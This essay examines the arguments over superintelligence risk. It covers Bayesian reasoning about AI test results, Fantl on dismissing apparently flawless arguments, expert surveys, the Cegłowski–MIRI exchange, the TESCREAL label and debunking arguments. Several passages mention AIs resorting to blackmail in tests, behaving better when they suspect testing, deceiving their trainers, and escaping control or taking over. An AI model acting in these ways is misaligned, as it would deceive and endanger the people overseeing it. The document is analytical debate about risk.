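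A clean test is weaker evidence about an AI's motives than a case of blackmail, and how much weaker depends on how often each kind of AI would resort to blackmail. Suppose an AI with alien motives would do so in 10% of tests, and an AI with friendly motives in 1%. One case of blackmail then multiplies the odds of alien motives by ten, while a clean test multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it takes about 24 clean tests to cancel one case of blackmail. This assumes that the tests are independent and that the AI does not behave better when it suspects a test. Conversations with chatbots may not meet these conditions, so millions of pleasant ones may count as far fewer than millions of tests.

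Defenders of the book rejected the demand for data. One cited "logical rudeness", a LessWrong term for unfair ways of avoiding an argument. Another wrote that some dangerous behaviour will not appear, or will be trivially easy to correct, until systems are very capable. This commenter argued that if a person can already work out how a machine might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a cleverer machine will do it. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That complaint is fair if the critics would accept no experiment. But an argument about what training does to a machine depends on premises about training that people can check.

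Barnett and colleagues dispute one of these premises. Natural selection acts on people only through their genes, which contain nothing a person learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This weakens the analogy with evolution, but upbringing works on a brain that evolved to learn from other people, which a neural network doesn't have.

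The two sides also disagree about whether anyone will get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no such sharp division. They expect AIs to pass through a middle range where, like Microsoft, they are hard to control but can't take over the world, and where people can find and fix problems. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company did this.

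All of that evidence comes from systems that people could still correct, so it cannot settle what would happen with one they couldn't. But it does suggest a test that either side can run without a superintelligence. If repairs made to one generation of models keep working in the next, Barnett and colleagues have a better case for carrying on. If stronger models keep failing in ways that tests on weaker ones gave no sign of, there is less reason to expect a warning in time.

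## Whether a critic may decline the argument and still be counted

Very few people can test whether a repair to one generation of AI models still works in the next, or find the fault in a growth model. Many others have read some of the case for superintelligence, found each step plausible, could not find the error, and still disbelieve the conclusion. Carrico refused the technical discussion because its subject had no scientific standing. A critic who grants the subject some standing may still wonder whether it is reasonable to dismiss an argument without being able to fault it, and whether anyone should give that opinion any weight.

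### Arguments too clever for their audience

Most people have seen a trick proof that 1 = 0, and those who can't find the invalid step don't start to doubt arithmetic. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people can also keep their knowledge about religion, politics or science when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" to someone who has spent significant time on it, finds each step compelling and cannot expose a flaw, and "misleading" if its conclusion is false.

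Fantl starts from the fact that unsurprising evidence proves little. One toss that lands heads hardly suggests a weighted coin, because a fair coin does that half the time. Likewise, an argument's apparent flawlessness is good evidence for its conclusion only if a misleading argument would probably have looked worse to the same reader. Let M mean that the argument is misleading, and AF that it is apparently flawless to this reader. Then by Bayes' rule:

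P(M|AF) = P(AF|M) × P(M) / P(AF)

Suppose a statistician and a novice are both 95% sure that a statistical argument is misleading. The statistician finds no flaw in 80% of sound arguments of this kind and in only 10% of misleading ones. If she finds no flaw in this one, her confidence that it is misleading should fall to (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 70%. The novice finds no flaw in 60% of arguments of either sort, so he learns nothing about whether the conclusion is true when he finds no flaw in this one, and his confidence stays at 95%.

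According to what Fantl calls the Novice Knowledge Principle, people can often go on knowing something after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it, if the argument uses methods or kinds of evidence they are not trained to judge. Understanding the argument is not enough training, because the flaw may lie in something it leaves out. A reader of *AI 2027* could follow its growth curve without knowing that a different curve fitted the same data.

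Fantl thinks people should not engage open-mindedly with an argument they know to be misleading, because doing so means being willing to lose confidence in their own view if they can't find a flaw in the argument. Engaging with a closed mind is often no better, since it tends to be insincere, disrespectful or ineffective, and it can lend credibility to a falsehood. So he thinks that in some cases people should not engage at all.

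The Victorian mathematician William Clifford would object that people with no time to study a question should have no time to believe anything about it. Fantl replies that a belief can rest on evidence its holder is able to judge. Few people can evaluate climate data, but most can recognise that climate scientists agree, and this entitles them to dismiss a maverick's technical case against global warming. People who deny global warming can't use the same defence, because the expert testimony is against them. Fantl admits that many people judge testimony badly, and cites a 2016 study in which American students, from middle school to college, did very poorly at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

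A harder case for the principle is a patient whose surgeon has told him that a bone in his wrist is broken. In the office of his employer's doctor, he sees his X-ray with the bone circled and a note that there is no visible fracture. He can't read X-rays, so the principle seems to let him ignore the X-ray, yet he plainly ought to become less sure. Fantl answers that such an X-ray would be surprising if the bone were broken, and the patient needs no training to see that. But on controversial subjects, people should expect to come across persuasive arguments for false conclusions, so one more such argument is only weak evidence for its conclusion.

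By that standard, it was no surprise in 2007 that somebody had a clever argument for superintelligence. It is more surprising that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in AI, now warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Their warning is testimony, so a critic can't dismiss it as too technical. But Yann LeCun, who is about as eminent, thinks there is almost no risk. A critic of the singularity therefore can't rely on a consensus the way a believer in global warming can.

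Fantl's principle also does not protect a belief that rests only on a lack of evidence for the alternative. People know there is no mammal with 37 legs because nobody has ever seen one, and someone who seems to see one loses that knowledge. A critic who disbelieves in superintelligence only because nobody has yet produced good evidence for it is in the same position.

Some critics also decline the argument because people have so often predicted disaster from new machines. Fantl discusses this reasoning as the "here-we-go-again" induction, and suggests in a note that fear of new technology may make people too receptive to arguments that it is dangerous. He hopes some restricted version will work, but he does not rely on the induction because the unrestricted version would also let people dismiss today's science on the grounds that earlier science turned out wrong.

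A critic who claims less than knowledge can still use the arithmetic. If a novice's failure to find a flaw is uninformative, it leaves a credence of 5% at 5% and a credence of 40% at 40%. The novice may keep the same credence, but needs an independent reason for having started there. The same applies to a novice who believes in superintelligence and can't answer a technical objection to it. Proponents who want to change such readers' minds could present the opposing case well, since, as Fantl points out, doing so trains readers to judge the proponents' own case. Readers who have had that training and still find no flaw have less excuse for ignoring the argument.

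### "The people who should really know"

Anyone who relies on testimony has to decide whose testimony to trust. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to its subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" regarded AI as a threat to humanity.

His evidence was a one-question poll, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen.

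In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who gave later dates were not worried. Russell had given a later date himself and was worried. He and Dafoe noted that the same results would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date, and that Bostrom had asked about danger. In his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

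Dafoe and Russell made the stronger argument in this exchange, since a danger more than 25 years away is still a danger. But "on balance bad" covers many outcomes much milder than extinction, so their own figure is weaker support for existential risk than it looks. It is also unclear whether the most cited AI researchers are the people who should really know, because building influential programs is a different skill from foreseeing what much stronger programs will do to a society.

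Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said both sides agreed on the need for data. According to FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed and where Dafoe was a research associate, a fuller comparison found Etzioni's results similar to those of an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. The two sides disagreed mostly about what the survey answers meant.

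Etzioni later said what would worry him, which jimf had not done in 2007. *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists his warning signs, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since learned to handle Winograd schemas.

### Agreement among those who chose to read

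Etzioni asked the fellows nothing else, so his figures can't be used to compare the answers of those who had studied Bostrom's argument with the answers of those who hadn't. Proponents often say that this is the comparison that matters, and that people who study the argument tend to accept it. The economist Philip Trammell thought such agreement might mean very little. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduces the core of Trammell's essay of the same name.

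Trammell describes how people deal with an uncommon claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments, and how compelling each person finds it depends on its real strength plus some random error. Those who find it too weak drop out. The others put their remaining objections to a believer and hear a second round in reply. After a few rounds, most of those who have gone deeply into the subject believe the claim, because only people who found the early arguments compelling enough to continue heard the later ones.

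Suppose 50 out of 1,000 experts find an idea plausible at first sight. Of those 50, 20 (40%) go on to study it, but only 19 (2%) of the other 950 do. Nobody changes their mind. Among the 39 who have studied the idea, 51% agree with it, compared with 5% of all the experts. A proponent could truthfully report that experts who have studied the idea are about ten times as likely to agree with it as experts overall.

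A long argument can mislead its supporters even when most people would accept any given step. Suppose a case has five steps, and 80% of the people who hear each step accept it and go on to the next. Of 1,000 people who start, about 410 hear the last step and about 328 accept it. So 80% of those who hear the whole case believe it, but only about a third would if all 1,000 heard it through. Believers can also correctly tell any sceptic that most people who have considered her objection reject it, because 80% of those who heard the step where she left accepted it. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position".

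*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* describes people who sound like Trammell's dropouts. Its author interviewed 22 effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers) who doubted the danger from AI or thought the movement overrated it. The author had also met many such sceptics in casual conversation, some of whom had well-reasoned arguments. Others raised objections that the author thought had been convincingly refuted somewhere, but they had never come across the refutation and had stopped thinking about the matter. Nobody knows how many of them it would have persuaded.

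In an exchange that Noosphere89 quotes, the writer 1a3orn added that a movement may even benefit from a bad argument near the start. Email fraudsters tell absurd stories so that wary people give up early and only the credulous remain. A weak early argument, or a rude leader, may similarly drive off the people best able to refute later arguments, even if nobody in the movement intends it.

Studying a subject can also correct people's views of it. Doctors who have studied vaccines mostly trust them, and hardly anyone thinks this is only because trusting people go to medical school. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) takes a strong form of this view. It classifies sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and attributes the lack of urgency about AI to a lack of education. That may be true of some sceptics, but a classification that assumes every objection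 is a mistake can't be evidence that the objectors would change their minds if they read more.

Raemon, a LessWrong user, offered better evidence, though it comes from one person. For a while he had held back for the reason Fantl gives, that he could imagine clever people convincing him of the danger from AI even if it was not real. Over about four years he read the critics' replies, including Robin Hanson's, and came to trust the critics less because they so often did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for an argument, but thought strong selection made that evidence weak. By then Raemon was also partway through the process that Trammell describes, so he may have misjudged which replies were bad.

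Of the 39 experts who studied the idea, 19 began as sceptics. If reading informs people and 10 of those 19 come round, then 30 of the 39 agree, or 77%. If reading changes nobody's mind but only 6 of the 950 sceptics study the idea, then 20 of 26 readers agree, which is also 77%. An outsider who knows only that 77% of the well-read agree can't tell which happened. Knowing what the readers thought before they started, and how many of the initial doubters changed their minds, would help far more.

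### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the most direct attempt to measure familiarity with the arguments. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from interviews with AI researchers.

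One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as survival. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the proportion who had heard of it.) Every participant had at least some knowledge of machine learning algorithms.

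People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites him as having shown that experts' disagreement "follows partly" from differences in their exposure to safety ideas.

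The results do not show that. Familiarity accounts statistically for about 5% of the variation in that belief (a correlation of −0.23), and the correlation would be the same whether reading made people worried or worried people did the reading. A person's job might also explain both their familiarity and their belief. AI safety researchers have to know these terms, and few people choose that career if they think the danger is imaginary. In Field's sample, they rated the statement about overstated risks at 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the averages he gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

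Knowing a term is also a poor measure of whether someone knows the argument. Although 63% of participants barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Many had evidently come across the idea without its name, or thought of it themselves.

Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply to his survey, and only about 10% of those he emailed did. Of the participants, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Depending on the views of those who did not reply, the figure for everyone he emailed could be anywhere from about 8% to 98%. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey can't narrow the range.

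Some experts stay out of surveys on principle. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take a survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Half of those who answered put the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Surveyors should not count Dietterich's refusal as a forecast of 0%. But if researchers who find the question misguided also tend to think the risk is low, leaving them out makes the profession look more worried than it is. Surveyors could reduce the problem by offering "I reject the question" as an answer and publishing how many people choose it.

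### Giving people something to read

Field also assigned readings at random, to separate the effect of reading from the choice to read. Each participant got one of four short texts: Stuart Russell on the problem of aligning AI with human aims, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and they spent a few minutes on it. The result is weak evidence that short extracts have little effect on concern, and hardly any evidence about the effect of serious study.

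Longer essays seem to have a larger effect. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander found that essays on AI risk made readers more concerned, whether or not they already knew the subject well. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. This is evidence that reading can change some people's minds, although people who volunteer to read essays for a blog are also a selected group.

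People may still change their minds after reading an argument for reasons that have little to do with its quality. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports a survey in which about 570 people estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and each saw one of eleven arguments, including a control. One AI Impacts reader found it embarrassing for humanity that adding counterarguments "so dramatically reverses the sign" of the effect, and suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might reverse it again. If people move towards whatever they read last, a one-sided reading list will lead them to agree with whichever side it presents.

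A fair test would therefore choose experts at random, record their opinions, pay them to study the best case for each side for weeks, and then ask them again. If most of the initial sceptics changed their minds, critics who had declined to study the argument would have good reason to trust their own first impressions less. If few did, proponents could no longer attribute the majority's doubts to unfamiliarity with the argument. Structured debates between forecasters have since come closer to this test than any survey.

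## Explaining the opponent instead of answering the argument

People who decline to study the case for superintelligence often say that those who accept it want a god, a grant, or an excuse to ignore the poor. Proponents say that critics are protecting their salaries or their self-respect. Such an explanation becomes a debunking argument when it implies that people would hold the belief whether or not it were true, so the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.

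Bayes' rule shows how much explaining an opponent's belief can achieve. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date, then learns that a group of well-informed people expect it. She thinks they would be five times as likely to say so if it were coming as if it were not, so her credence rises to (0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9), or about 36%. Later she discovers that they would have said the same thing in either case. Their testimony now gives her no evidence, so her credence returns to 10%. She needs a reason to doubt the claim itself to go below 10%, because a witness with no credibility can still be right by accident.

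### Cegłowski's talk and the reply

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb about what he called "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He knew he was easily persuaded. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of the talk, describes how he used to drive home through the Vermont forest at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Years later he was delighted to read Scott Alexander on "epistemic learned helplessness". Alexander had found that cranks' alternative histories convinced him one after another, even though they contradicted each other, and he concluded that he could not trust his own judgement of such things.

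Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine strangers in funny robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will land in two years. After an hour, the person at the door can find no fault in their case. On the inside view, which considers only the argument, that person should believe them. On the outside view, which also considers who is making it, the strangers live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the person's experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski thought the case for superintelligence failed on both views. He argued each objection separately, so his audience can reject one and accept the other.

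Cegłowski's eleven inside-view arguments are mostly jokes with a point. He argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so a very intelligent machine without a body may have little power over people. Cegłowski's roommate was the smartest person he had ever met and spent his time playing World of Warcraft, so an intelligent machine may not want to do much. Nobody can become the greatest neurosurgeon alive by finding the part of their brain that is good at neurosurgery and repeatedly operating on it. Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip on a desert island, because their ability depends on a whole civilisation.

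In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a point-by-point answer to Cegłowski. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argued that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. It could also install better code in itself, which a surgeon cannot do with neurons, and fill a rack of servers with copies of itself instead of recruiting a village of experts. MIRI partly agreed with the argument about the roommate. It accepted that machines with limited ambitions would be safer, but said that companies have commercial reasons to build more ambitious ones, so somebody should work out how to limit them.

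These are claims about machines, and a reader can compare them. The brain-surgery argument is weaker now that AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. The desert-island argument has held up better, because the castaways lack factories and suppliers as well as colleagues, and running many copies of an AI supplies only the colleagues.

Cegłowski's outside-view arguments are about believers. He called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0", a way for atheists to have a God by imagining that they will build one. Like Carrico in 2007, he described the machine as having the attributes of God, but he added that it might turn out to be the Devil. In his account, believers must act at once, and the cause needs money. He counted four ways superintelligence offers immortality, including resurrection from other people's memories. Carrico had also called the movement a "Robot Cult",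 while the social scientists Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi have instead traced its ancestry to science fiction. Cegłowski concluded that the arguments for superintelligence appeal to religious instincts, which makes them hard to give up once accepted.

MIRI replied that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis would have lost money. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and one has to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. MIRI also proposed that an objection is useful if it works better against false claims than against true ones, as "what you said implies 0 = 1" does. Ridicule fails this test, because a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to ridicule as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5.

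The test is a good one, and the comparison with religion partly passes it. Suppose that promises of immortality and urgent appeals for money accompany three in five false predictions of a transformed world but only one in five true ones. Someone who gives a prediction a 10% chance of being true should then lower that to about 3.6% on learning that it has those features. The figure can fall below its starting point because the record of similar predictions is evidence about the claim, whereas a debunking argument concerns only the witnesses. However, a person who started at 10% may already have taken that record into account, in which case they should not make the reduction again.

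MIRI's other example was Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose new varieties of wheat helped prevent famines. If Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, critics taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since almost nobody who makes such a prediction is right. But giving his claim a low probability at first would have done no lasting harm if they had then examined the wheat.

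That is roughly what MIRI recommended. It accepted that people should lower their credence when an idea looks cranky, but held that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that someone who has assessed an argument can ignore the appearance of the person who made it. A house buyer cares whether the surveyor who passed the roof works for the seller, but a roofer who has inspected the roof does not need to. This answers Cegłowski if his listeners can assess the argument themselves, but he had described himself as someone who could not, and who had a record of being persuaded. MIRI did not rely entirely on its own rule. It added that the surface appearances looked pretty good, and listed ten respected researchers in a footnote.

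The rest of Cegłowski's outside view was about what the belief does to people. He quoted Bostrom's list of abilities a machine would need to take over the world, among them strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and said that believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be using it as a checklist. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator. MIRI answered that nobody would set the budget for nuclear security based on their opinion of the physicist Leó Szilárd's temperament. That is right about budgets, but Cegłowski was also asking who should have power. Altman has since become the head of OpenAI, and it matters more whether people like him can be trusted if they are right about the technology.

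MIRI ended with five propositions and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any one of them. One was that machines can use computing power to improve themselves, doubling their abilities in closer to weeks than years. Another was that a general problem solver would be easier to build without empathy than with it. Critics who want to change MIRI's mind can therefore start by disputing any of the five, none of which concerns religion.

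Cegłowski's own opening story also supports examining the argument. In 1945 someone wondered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Although the idea was apocalyptic, the physicists at Los Alamos checked it by calculation. Cegłowski said they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas he thought the study of minds had reached about the stage of seventeenth-century alchemy. If so, nobody should put much trust in a calculation about superintelligence, including a reassuring one.

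### Calling an argument religious

"The Rapture of the Nerds" became a popular name for the singularity. It refers to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to carry believers up to heaven. In 2009 Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute objected to the phrase in an attack on the science fiction writer Charles Stross. Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* reproduces part of the attack, and both men commented on it.

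Stross said he was agnostic about whether a singularity would be good for humanity. He objected to counting on one to arrive in time to save us, just as an engineer should not count on a material that nobody has invented. Anissimov answered that many singularitarians thought a successful singularity might never happen, and that people assumed otherwise because they found the picture of silly nerds aping fundamentalists so seductive. His reply was useful because the comparison with religion implies that believers feel sure of being saved, and critics can check this by asking them.

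Another commenter, who favoured Anissimov's side, argued that Stross, who was 44, was sceptical because ageing brains become closed to new ideas. The commenter added that Stross might also fear for his income, because readers who expected a singularity would find that his novels dated quickly. Anissimov had used the same novels to attribute the opposite interest to Stross, complaining that they promoted the singularity and that he was working against himself by playing it down.

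That November Anissimov called his own critics religious. His target was Futurisms, a blog of The New Atlantis, an American journal that has published many critics of transhumanism. He quoted an article's claim that all prominent opponents of transhumanism were religious, and said these opponents wanted immortality, as he did, but thought they could get it by magic. The Futurisms writers replied that calling an argument religious or exposing the beliefs behind it does not refute it. They said they had relied only on reasons that anyone could assess, and had never argued that people should accept death because paradise follows.

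Anissimov conceded in the comments that his post was not a refutation, and that he had found no religious material on the blog but had assumed its writers were religious. He still thought that religion shapes people's judgements about bioethics even when they do not mention it. That may well be true, but it would matter only if their stated reasons depended on religion.

The New Atlantis sometimes broke its own rule. In the same reply, it said that transhumanist promises rested largely on "faith and fantasy". In another post, it compared Anissimov's singularity to Marx's communism and detected "the logic of crusading totalitarianism". The second charge had at least some basis, because Anissimov had written that his side would do whatever it took, within reason, and that governments were not going to stop them. Such a statement of intent is a good reason to worry about people, whether or not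 their forecast is correct.

In the one productive exchange in the November thread, Yudkowsky challenged the blog to name a single paper from its side that engaged with "advanced" transhumanist writing, meaning work on the level of Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Max More or himself, not Kurzweil. The blog named a 2008 book chapter by one of its contributors, Charles Rubin, on More, Bostrom and others. It added that Bostrom had declined an offer to respond to Rubin in a different book. A commenter, probably Yudkowsky, granted that the chapter seemed "reasonably engaged".

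### "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined a more ambitious label, TESCREAL, in 2023. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, on the website of the research institute that Gebru founded, expands the acronym as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism, and adherents of both hope to settle the stars. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

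Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They find the same racism, ableism and contempt for the poor in the AGI movement today, and say that its members use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper with the question of how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates people to build it. The paper's history answers that question, and a reader who cites it as proof that AGI is impossible is using it to answer a different one.

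A claim with bad origins can still be true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which opponents of eugenics use every day. A claim's origins can still show where to look for a mistake. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which adopts the TESCREAL label, says that the movement relies on early eugenicists' ideas about IQ. If proponents inherited the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, and if eugenicists favoured that assumption because it let them rank people, then someone should check it again. That check is a technical matter, and it might show that the assumption is sound.

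Gebru and Torres also compare the movement to Christianity because it offers a choice between utopia and apocalypse. *Whose Safety?* adds that fear of the apocalypse has not stopped believers from building the machine but made them want to build it first. This claim is about the belief's effects and does not require the belief to be false.

A simpler explanation for the interest in extinction is that the people worried about it are rich. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the argument that elites worry about AI killing everyone because an AI that harmed only some people would probably spare them. This may explain why a billionaire gives money to prevent extinction and none to challenge biased software. But it would explain a billionaire's worry about asteroids equally well, and asteroids are a real danger, so the explanation doesn't show that the worry about AI is mistaken.

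Brennan gives the label some credit in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agreed on, such as choosing leaders by vote. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who take part in the same conversation as if they held every belief in the bundle. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. The label is also a poor guide to policy. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so sides with Yudkowsky against Andreessen.

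Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who believe AI might kill everyone within thirty years worry about AI, people who do not believe it worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This slightly overstates the case, since longtermism makes even a small risk of extinction seem more important. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2050 does not need to care about unborn generations to object.

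Gebru and Torres's paper makes a second argument that does not depend on history, and Jaiswal (2025) puts it first in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. It objects to trying to build a "safe" system whose applications nobody has defined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures. Yudkowsky could accept most of this argument, and an AI builder who has never heard of Galton still has to answer it.

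Other critics point to the power of the people who tell the story. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the story has very little to do with scientific consensus and comes from "particular corridors of power". The first claim is fair, since surveys find researchers divided, but that division does not support a confident denial either. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats superintelligence, space colonies and immortality as parts of one faith in salvation through technology. He also argues that the plans are scientifically implausible, and only this second argument helps a reader judge whether they would work.

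### Scepticism treated as denial

The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has made the most systematic attempt to explain the other side. His 2021 survey sorts objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The bias group includes keeping quiet about dangers for fear of losing funding, and refusing to consider a prospect because it is dreadful. It also includes the objection that most AI researchers are not worried, which is a claim about expert opinion. That claim may be mistaken, but making it is no more biased than citing experts who are worried.

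Yampolskiy compares AI researchers who deny the danger with tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and oil companies that rejected climate science despite knowing better. He quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Salaries and stock options do influence people, and their influence is better established than that of a religious instinct. But the evidence that cigarettes are dangerous came from studies that found cancers in smokers. The tobacco companies' motives explain why they kept denying the danger. No such studies exist yet for superintelligence, so Yampolskiy's comparison relies on AI researchers' motives in place of that evidence.

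Yampolskiy partly allows for this. He reserves "denial" for people who dismiss risks from AI systems that exist or soon will, and thinks "skepticism" is fairer for superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker. He is less careful about consensus. He defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, yet says in his conclusion that most mainstream AI researchers are sceptical. When critics say that most AI researchers are unconcerned, he replies that nobody gets to vote on truth, but that would also rule out appealing to a consensus in support of AI safety.

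The survey describes Cegłowski as a web developer and lists him among people without the right expertise. Yampolskiy calls several of his arguments too weak to be worth describing and says that luckily others have taken the time to address them. In his acknowledgements, Yampolskiy admits that he is biased too, since an AI safety researcher gains when the field flourishes. He also suggests giving the evidence to juries of scientists from unrelated fields. These jurors would have less to gain from either answer, but they would need a lot of teaching, and the two sides would have to agree on the teachers.

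The longer 2023 survey begins with a promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy later take a better position, saying that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda and suggesting that readers consider the question for both sides. They also answer the charge that AI safety is a scheme to collect money. If safety proved easy and all the researchers lost their jobs, they write, humanity would be better off. That is true, but the charge was about what researchers want, and people do not always welcome good news that puts them out of work.

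Seth Baum, a risk researcher, drew a distinction that applies to individual statements instead of whole camps. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), he defined politicised scepticism as doubt expressed publicly for a purpose other than better understanding, such as preventing regulation, and contrasted it with intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding. One person can have both aims and may use the same words for each. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He found nothing in 2018 that resembled the tobacco industry's campaigns, although he suspected that some academics were protecting their field's reputation, which had been damaged by earlier failed promises about AI.

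Baum expected politicised doubt about superintelligence to work well if companies tried it, because the people who know most about AI also build it. It is as if tobacco agronomists had been in charge of finding out whether tobacco causes cancer. He also noted that a company might profess alarm for the same reason another professes doubt, since alarm makes it look responsible and may keep regulators away. So inferring a company's motive requires evidence beyond its conclusion, such as internal documents that contradict its public statements.

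### Newton against Marcus

After a conference on AI in December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that critics outside the field mostly think AI "is fake and sucks", while those who work on it think it "is real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp and made Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, the chief example of the first.

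Part of the essay is about AI. Newton wrote that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that its abilities kept growing. Marcus had published prompts that defeated early GPT models, and GPT-4 later answered them correctly. The rest of the essay is about the critics, who Newton said were taking a "phony comfort" in the idea that all of this would soon disappear. He admitted that Marcus did not exactly say AI was fake, but thought Marcus's arguments were useful to people who did.

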